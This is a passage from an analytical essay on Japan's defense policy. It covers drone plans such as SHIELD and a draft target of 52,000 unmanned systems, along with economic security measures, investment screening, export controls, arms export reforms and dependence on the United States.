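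Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel at the Center for Security Policy in Washington, said that Japan should deal with its personnel shortage by making military service a well-paid and respected career, rather than by focusing on robots, AI or reorganization. He also wanted the navy and air force to double in size. Ryoichi Oriki, a former chief of the SDF's Joint Staff, was more favorable to the technology and wanted AI to speed up intelligence analysis and command. But he said Japan must first work out where its future way of fighting requires people. In his view, there is no simple formula for how many people a given number of drones can replace.

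Oriki's point is hard to dispute, because even without a pilot on board, a drone needs people to launch it, repair it, protect its communications and study what it records. One operator may control many drones if software does most of the flying, whereas a large surveillance drone can need a sizable ground crew. The savings in personnel depend on the system and on how much autonomy the SDF allow.

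Newsham's position conflicts more directly with Jimbo's, because in October 2022 Jimbo gave recruiting difficulties as a reason for unmanned systems. Better pay could help the SDF compete for young people, but it cannot increase their number. Doubling the navy and air force would also require far more personnel and money, and China would still have the larger forces. But Newsham's warning is useful, because a government that expects drones to solve its staffing problem may put off improving pay and conditions.

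### From SHIELD to 52,000 unmanned systems

The government's plans have moved in the direction Jimbo recommended. The main project is SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a network of unmanned systems to defend Japan's coasts. The plan calls for more than ten types of drones in several layers, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Mass Drone Use for Coastal Defense* (2026). Some will attack ships, some will collect information and others will protect radar sites.

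The Defense Ministry plans to establish SHIELD in fiscal 2027 and has 100.1 billion yen for unmanned assets in the fiscal 2026 budget. That is only about 1% of a defense budget that, according to *Defense of Japan 2026*, exceeded 9 trillion yen for the first time. The ministry still has to solve the problem of communicating with the drones, among other problems. It also wants to put AI on frontline equipment so that units can keep operating when they lose their connection to headquarters.

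SHIELD is a coastal defense meant to stop an enemy near Japan, whereas Jimbo wanted theater denial to disrupt operations much farther away. The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027 comes closer to his idea. According to the Associated Press story in Newsday, the ministry intends to use attack drones together with long-range missiles to make counterstrikes cheaper, and it is requesting money for drones that can be launched from above or under water.

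Some of the new drones are expensive. Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* reports that the same request includes 292.2 billion yen for 17 MQ-9B SeaGuardians, which are large surveillance aircraft. That is about 17 billion yen each, and the total is nearly three times the fiscal 2026 budget for unmanned assets. A SeaGuardian can watch a wide area of sea for a long time, but the SDF could not afford to lose many.

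The largest figures come from a preliminary draft of the next Defense Buildup Program. Kyodo's report, which Japan Today published as *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*, gives a target of some 52,000 unmanned systems over the five years from fiscal 2027. About 50,000 would be aircraft:

- some 10,000 for long-distance attacks on targets on land;
- about 7,500 for intelligence and surveillance;
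- around 1,300 for defense against ships.

The report does not specify the roles of the remaining 31,000 or so. The draft also includes about 200 unmanned underwater vehicles for tasks such as laying mines and using long-range missiles, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *Japan Plans to Buy 52,000 Unmanned Systems in Five Years* (2026), which cites Kyodo.

In Jimbo's Taiwan example, the main targets are ships, but the draft includes nearly eight times as many drones for attacking land targets as for defense against ships. This may be partly because Japan is also buying anti-ship missiles. The draft includes over 9 trillion yen for long-range weapons of all kinds.

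AI and unmanned systems would receive about 7 trillion yen, six times as much as under the current program. Even if all of it went to the 52,000 systems, they would average about 135 million yen each, less than a hundredth of the price of a SeaGuardian. Most would therefore have to be small and cheap, as expected of an attritable force.

The draft also supports Jimbo's emphasis on endurance. It provides about 10 trillion yen to prepare for a prolonged war, with enough ammunition, missiles and fuel for a year of fighting. Oriki thought it would be difficult to build stocks on that scale, because Japan would also need storage sites and a stronger national infrastructure.

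It is uncertain how much of this plan will survive. When Kyodo reported the draft in September 2026, senior officials were discussing total defense spending of 70 to 80 trillion yen over five years, which Kyodo said raises the question of how a heavily indebted country would pay. The figure of 52,000 is only a planning figure until the cabinet adopts the program.

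## Defense technology, industry and the US–Japan alliance

The plan for 52,000 unmanned systems depends on companies that can build them, and civilian firms have much of the necessary skill. Jimbo argued in 2021 that if civilian industry drives military innovation, the government has to work with private companies and universities. Military technology therefore belongs in discussions of economic security, which means protecting a country from economic pressure and the loss of important technology.

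Most of what he proposed has since become policy in some form. There is no evidence that he caused this, and others had already raised some of the ideas. The LDP had published a proposal for an economic security strategy a year before his essay, and Kishida had appointed Japan's first minister for economic security in October 2021.

### Strategic autonomy and indispensability

Jimbo named "strategic autonomy" and "indispensability" as Japan's goals in economic security but did not define them. Both terms come from the LDP proposal of December 2020, according to *The Dilemma of Promoting and Controlling Technology* (2024), an article in the journal of CISTEC, a Japanese research center on trade controls. A country has strategic autonomy if it does not rely on others so heavily that they can coerce it, and strategic indispensability if others cannot easily do without it.

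An article from Keidanren (2022), Japan's main business federation, explains why autonomy is not enough. A country that depends less on others suffers less from their pressure, but they still lose nothing by applying it. If Japan is the only source of something they need, they risk losing their supply by putting pressure on Japan. Autonomy thus works rather like deterrence by denial, and indispensability like deterrence by punishment.

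Jimbo wanted Japan to search its industries for materials and basic technologies that could strengthen its defense, and to develop them. He has also used the term "strategic autonomy" in a military sense, telling Takenaka in 2023 that long-range weapons would give Japan more of it.

### Foreign investors, exports and secrets

Jimbo's proposals for protecting technology began with foreign investment. Since 2020, foreign investors have generally had to notify the government before buying 1% of a listed Japanese company in a sensitive industry. The threshold was previously 10%. Jimbo considered the screening too weak and wanted a permanent body with the authority to judge how an investment affects national security. His model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several government departments review foreign purchases together.

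Japan set up a similar body, the Japan Foreign Investment Committee, on 29 June 2026. The Finance Ministry and the National Security Secretariat chair it jointly, and the Defense Ministry's procurement agency is one of its main members, according to CISTEC's *Revision of the Foreign Exchange Act* (2026). A law passed a month earlier will also let the government screen some indirect purchases once the new rules take effect. For example, a company that buys a European firm with a stake in a Japanese sensor maker gains influence over the sensor maker without buying any of its shares directly.

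The committee has less power than Jimbo's proposal implied. Formal authority stays with the finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026). They must consult other parts of the government only when they think it necessary. The older system could already stop a deal. In April 2026, two months before the committee existed, the government recommended that an Asian fund halt its purchase of the machine-tool maker Makino Milling, according to *Trends in the Review of Investment Screening* (2026) by Yuki Kanemoto of the Daiwa Institute of Research. Kanemoto also expects the government to remove some information and communications industries from the list of sensitive sectors, which would loosen screening in places.

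Jimbo wanted companies and universities to apply export controls properly without being scared away from legitimate trade. The government has since extended its attention from goods to know-how, which is harder to control once it has left the country. Since 30 December 2024, companies have had to report to the government before signing certain contracts that would transfer listed technologies abroad, for example when they invest in a foreign firm or hire one to manufacture for them. The first list had 15 technologies, including methods for making ceramic capacitors and carbon-fiber materials (CISTEC, 2025). The government added battery technologies in June 2025. Jimbo hoped Japan would prove indispensable in these kinds of materials and components.

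He also called for security clearances for people in the defense industry, in companies with sensitive technology and in critical infrastructure. Japan already vetted people with access to defense and diplomatic secrets, including some employees of defense contractors, under a 2013 law. A law passed in May 2024 and in force since May 2025 extended vetting to sensitive economic information. Jimbo had wanted to protect confidential information held by industry, but the new law covers only information that the government holds and shares with companies, not a company's own trade secrets.

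### From research to equipment

Jimbo thought Japan had long done too little defense research. The Defense Ministry was already funding basic research with both civilian and military uses, and he wanted more projects to turn such research into finished equipment. He welcomed the ministry's request for 325.7 billion yen for research and development in fiscal 2022, an increase of 114.1 billion yen, or 54%.

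The cabinet had approved a smaller sum, about 291 billion yen, four days before his essay appeared. A year later, with the new defense documents, the research and development budget rose sharply to about 897 billion yen for fiscal 2023. These figures count the full value of contracts signed in a year, part of which the ministry pays later. A separate civilian-led program under the 2022 economic security law has supported 42 research themes.

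Universities have been slower to take part in defense research. The Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA), the Defense Ministry's procurement agency, reported in March 2026 that they and the national research institutes still played a smaller role in it than their counterparts abroad. One reason is a long-standing objection to military research among Japanese scientists. The Science Council of Japan, which represents them, declared in 1950 and 1967 that they should not do such research. It reaffirmed this in 2017 and warned that the Defense Ministry's research fund gave the government too much influence over the work.

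Jimbo's essay does not answer this objection. His premise about dual-use technology partly weakens the objection, since armed forces can use published civilian research whether or not a university accepts defense money. But it also weakens the case for bringing universities into defense projects, because the ministry could adapt much of their work without funding it.

### Joint development and American export controls

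Jimbo's model for international cooperation was the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that Japan and the United States developed together to destroy ballistic missiles by colliding with them. He wanted the two countries to develop the next generation of major equipment the same way. Their May 2024 agreement to develop an interceptor against hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can maneuver in flight, came closest to what he wanted.

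The two governments have since paid more attention to production. In October 2025 their defense ministers welcomed work on possible joint production of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2025). In May 2026 Koizumi proposed "Operation Supercharge" to speed up joint work on AMRAAM and the SM-3 Block IIA, according to the summary of that month's meeting. *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy*, a November Kyodo report in Japan Today, says the guidelines for the next National Defense Strategy will call for more cooperation on the defense industry.

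Jimbo was more critical of American export controls. The United States restricts what foreign companies may do with American dual-use products, even after they buy them, and it decides alone which foreign buyers to blacklist. He wanted Washington to negotiate such measures with its allies, and he wanted Japanese and American foreign and trade officials to hold regular high-level talks.

The foreign and trade ministers first met in this format in July 2022. But three months later, the United States unilaterally restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023. Washington consulted Tokyo mostly after choosing the policy.

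### The failed arms sales

Jimbo also wanted Japan to sell more weapons. Exports can strengthen defense companies that otherwise depend on small orders from the SDF, and they create ties with partner countries. Japan had relaxed its export ban in 2014, but by 2021 he could name only one success, the sale of air surveillance radars to the Philippines. Attempts to sell submarines to Australia, an air defense radar to Thailand and rescue aircraft to India had all failed. His count leaves out donations, such as the used training aircraft Japan had given the Philippine navy.

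The government has since removed most of the legal obstacles. In December 2023 it allowed exports of finished weapons made in Japan under foreign license to the licensing country, which let it send Patriot interceptors to the United States. In March 2024 it approved future exports of the fighter it is developing with Britain and Italy. In April 2026 it dropped the rule limiting other exports of finished equipment to five categories, such as rescue and surveillance, and it can now approve sales of lethal weapons to 17 partner governments, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

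The largest deal came before that reform, in August 2025, when Australia chose an improved version of Japan's Mogami-class frigate for a fleet of 11 ships. Japanese shipyards are to build the first three. The old rules allowed the deal because the two governments treated the project as joint development. Japan had also allowed arms exports in 2016, when Australia rejected its submarines, so looser rules were not the only thing it needed.

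Production capacity may now be a greater obstacle to defense exports than the law. In their *Reference Materials for the Defense Industry Working Group* (2026), the economy and defense ministries warned that supply was not keeping up with worldwide demand and that Japanese manufacturers were fully occupied with domestic orders. Until manufacturers expand, export orders and orders for the SDF will compete for the same factories.

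### Imported weapons as a form of dependence

In *A new tide of weapons imports, production and development*, published in the *Japan Times* on 15 August 2023, Jimbo called a country's reliance on imported weapons, and on weapons it builds under a foreign license, a "hidden relationship of dependence". A supplier of fighter jets or air defenses also provides training, maintenance and upgrades, and can influence the buyer's foreign policy by threatening to withhold them.

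His main example was India, which bought 66.5% of its imported weapons from Russia between 2000 and 2020. In 2022 and 2023, India abstained on all six UN General Assembly resolutions condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Jimbo thought its dependence on Russian arms was the main reason. The example gives his argument some support, but India also had other reasons to abstain, including cheap Russian oil and a long tradition of avoiding alliances.

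Jimbo reported that Japan imported 26.2% of its weapons, and that only Japan and China in the Indo-Pacific had both a sufficient defense industry and an import share of 30% or less. By his own reasoning, the import share understates Japan's dependence, because what matters is who supplies the most important equipment. Japan buys its F-35 fighters, Aegis systems and Tomahawk missiles from the United States, which provides almost all its arms imports.

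Jimbo acknowledged that Japan had relied on the United States for nearly all its major joint development projects. He therefore welcomed the decision to build the next fighter with Britain and Italy as "a step away from one-sided dependence on the U.S. arms industry" and a path to autonomy. In the same article, he called for closer defense cooperation with the United States to keep the alliance ahead of China in technology. He also wanted Japan to cooperate with more countries on AI, unmanned systems and other technologies that begin in the civilian market.

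More production at home would not necessarily be cheaper, and the argument for it is mainly about control. According to the Defense Ministry's *Evaluation of the Current National Defense Strategy and Defense Buildup Program* (2026), the price of an American F-35B rose by about 35%, from 17.9 billion yen in the fiscal 2023 budget to 24.2 billion in fiscal 2026. The price of the P-1, a patrol aircraft developed and built in Japan, rose by about 50% over the same period, from 30.5 to 46 billion yen. Inflation, a weaker yen and changes in specifications contributed to the increases.

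### Start-ups and wartime production

By June 2026, Jimbo was focusing on how quickly industry could deliver. He told *Nikkei* that Japan had to reform procurement so that many more companies could enter the defense industry, and that the government should give firms working on innovative technology more opportunities. He wanted to bring in start-ups and venture capital.

The existing system suits large contractors. In *Toward the Use of Start-ups* (2026), published two months before the interview, ATLA said that the ministry does not tell new companies clearly what the SDF need, that the paperwork takes a long time, that the companies bear most of the loss if a project fails, and that they are paid late. A start-up with enough cash for one year can go bankrupt while waiting for payment on a successful two-year project.

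The ministry's new fast-track scheme deals with part of this problem. Under it, the ministry funds development in advance, signs contracts with several companies early and drops the weaker candidates after testing their prototypes. Applications for the first round opened on 2 October 2026, according to Japan Today's *Defense Ministry to launch new system for incorporating startup tech*. The ministry asked for small attack drones that are cheap, easy to mass-produce and made from as many Japanese components as possible.

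The ministry was already planning this reform when Jimbo gave his interview, so he was supporting the direction of policy more than proposing a new one. ATLA had also said in *Working with Start-ups in Defense* (2026) that government contracts could improve a young company's credit and attract private money. That may not be enough for venture capital investors, who usually want to see a large market after the prototype. The draft target of 52,000 unmanned systems could provide that market if the cabinet keeps it and new companies win a good share of the orders.

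Jimbo also wanted to reorganize the defense industry so that it could keep making supplies and get them to the front during a war. According to the ministry's evaluation, arrangements for mass-producing drones in an emergency are at an early stage, and some suppliers have left the defense business even in peacetime. A maker of aircraft brakes and wheels and a maker of helicopter seats both left because of low profits, though other companies took over the work. The government can now own factories and let companies run them, so that private firms do not have to pay for capacity that might stand idle until a war.

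He also proposed that Japan and its allies and other partners share production and supply one another in an emergency, so that none of them runs out of ammunition. Stocks can run down quickly in wartime. The ministry cites an estimate that US forces used 130 to 250 SM-3 interceptors and more than 1,000 Tomahawks in 39 days of fighting against Iran.

Sharing missiles works best when only one partner is at war. In a conflict over Taiwan, Japan and the United States would probably need the same missiles at the same time, and moving them from one country to the other would not increase the total supply. Joint production would still help if it added factories before the war or brought in countries that were not fighting. Japan would also need safe routes for deliveries from abroad.

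### Sharing the risk

Jimbo's industrial proposals fit his view of the alliance. He told Takenaka in 2023 that Japan could no longer get a "free ride" on American strength and that the alliance would "cease to function" unless Japan did everything it could and showed it was willing to share the risk. He took the 2022 strategy's focus on Japan's own actions, the "70 to 80 percent" he described, as a sign that the government understood its responsibility for the alliance's survival.

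American pressure on Japan has continued. Tobias Harris, a US-based analyst of Japanese politics, told Kyodo that he expects even a Democratic president after 2028 to ask allies to do more (*Japan should boost strategic autonomy regardless of U.S. politics*, Japan Today). Grant Newsham similarly argued in the *Nikkei* article that many Americans would not accept soldiers dying for an ally that did nothing for the United States.

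"Cease to function" may be too strong. *Beyond a Zero-Sum Approach to U.S.-Japan Defense Burden Sharing*, from Jimbo's institute but not by him, argues that large changes are unlikely because each branch of the US military has its own interest in its bases in Japan. Washington would also find it hard to threaten Japan with withdrawal while strengthening its forces against China. The bases could therefore remain even if Japan did less. Jimbo's warning is more convincing about whether an American president would go to war for Japan, which the bases do not guarantee.

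### Integration and control

Jimbo wanted long-range weapons to let Japan handle smaller conflicts alone and, in a larger war, support American forces from outside the range of China's anti-access weapons. The same missiles can do both only if Japan can find targets without American help. The ministry acknowledges in its evaluation that the satellites and command systems needed for long-range strikes still have limited capability. If Japan relied on American data to locate a distant ship, Washington could in effect prevent the strike by withholding the data.

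AI creates similar pressure, because the ministry does not want the SDF to fall behind US forces. The ministry cites an American official's statement that the Maven program had cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. Buying American software might be the quickest way to close the gap, but it could leave Japan dependent on an American company for updates and changes. The new Defense AI Vision therefore includes a principle on keeping control of technology and data.

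When Japan developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 in the late 1980s and 1990s, the United States withheld the source code for the flight controls. Japanese engineers had to write their own, which added work but gave them software they could change. Japan is now developing the F-2's replacement with Britain and Italy, and one of its main aims is the freedom to modify the aircraft.

Joint production could reduce the imbalance. Japanese companies make important parts of the SM-3 Block IIA, so the United States also depends on Japan for that missile. This strategic indispensability within the alliance gives Tokyo a stronger position when the two governments negotiate over technology or export controls. Threatening to withhold the parts in wartime would be of little use, because doing so would weaken Japan's own defense.
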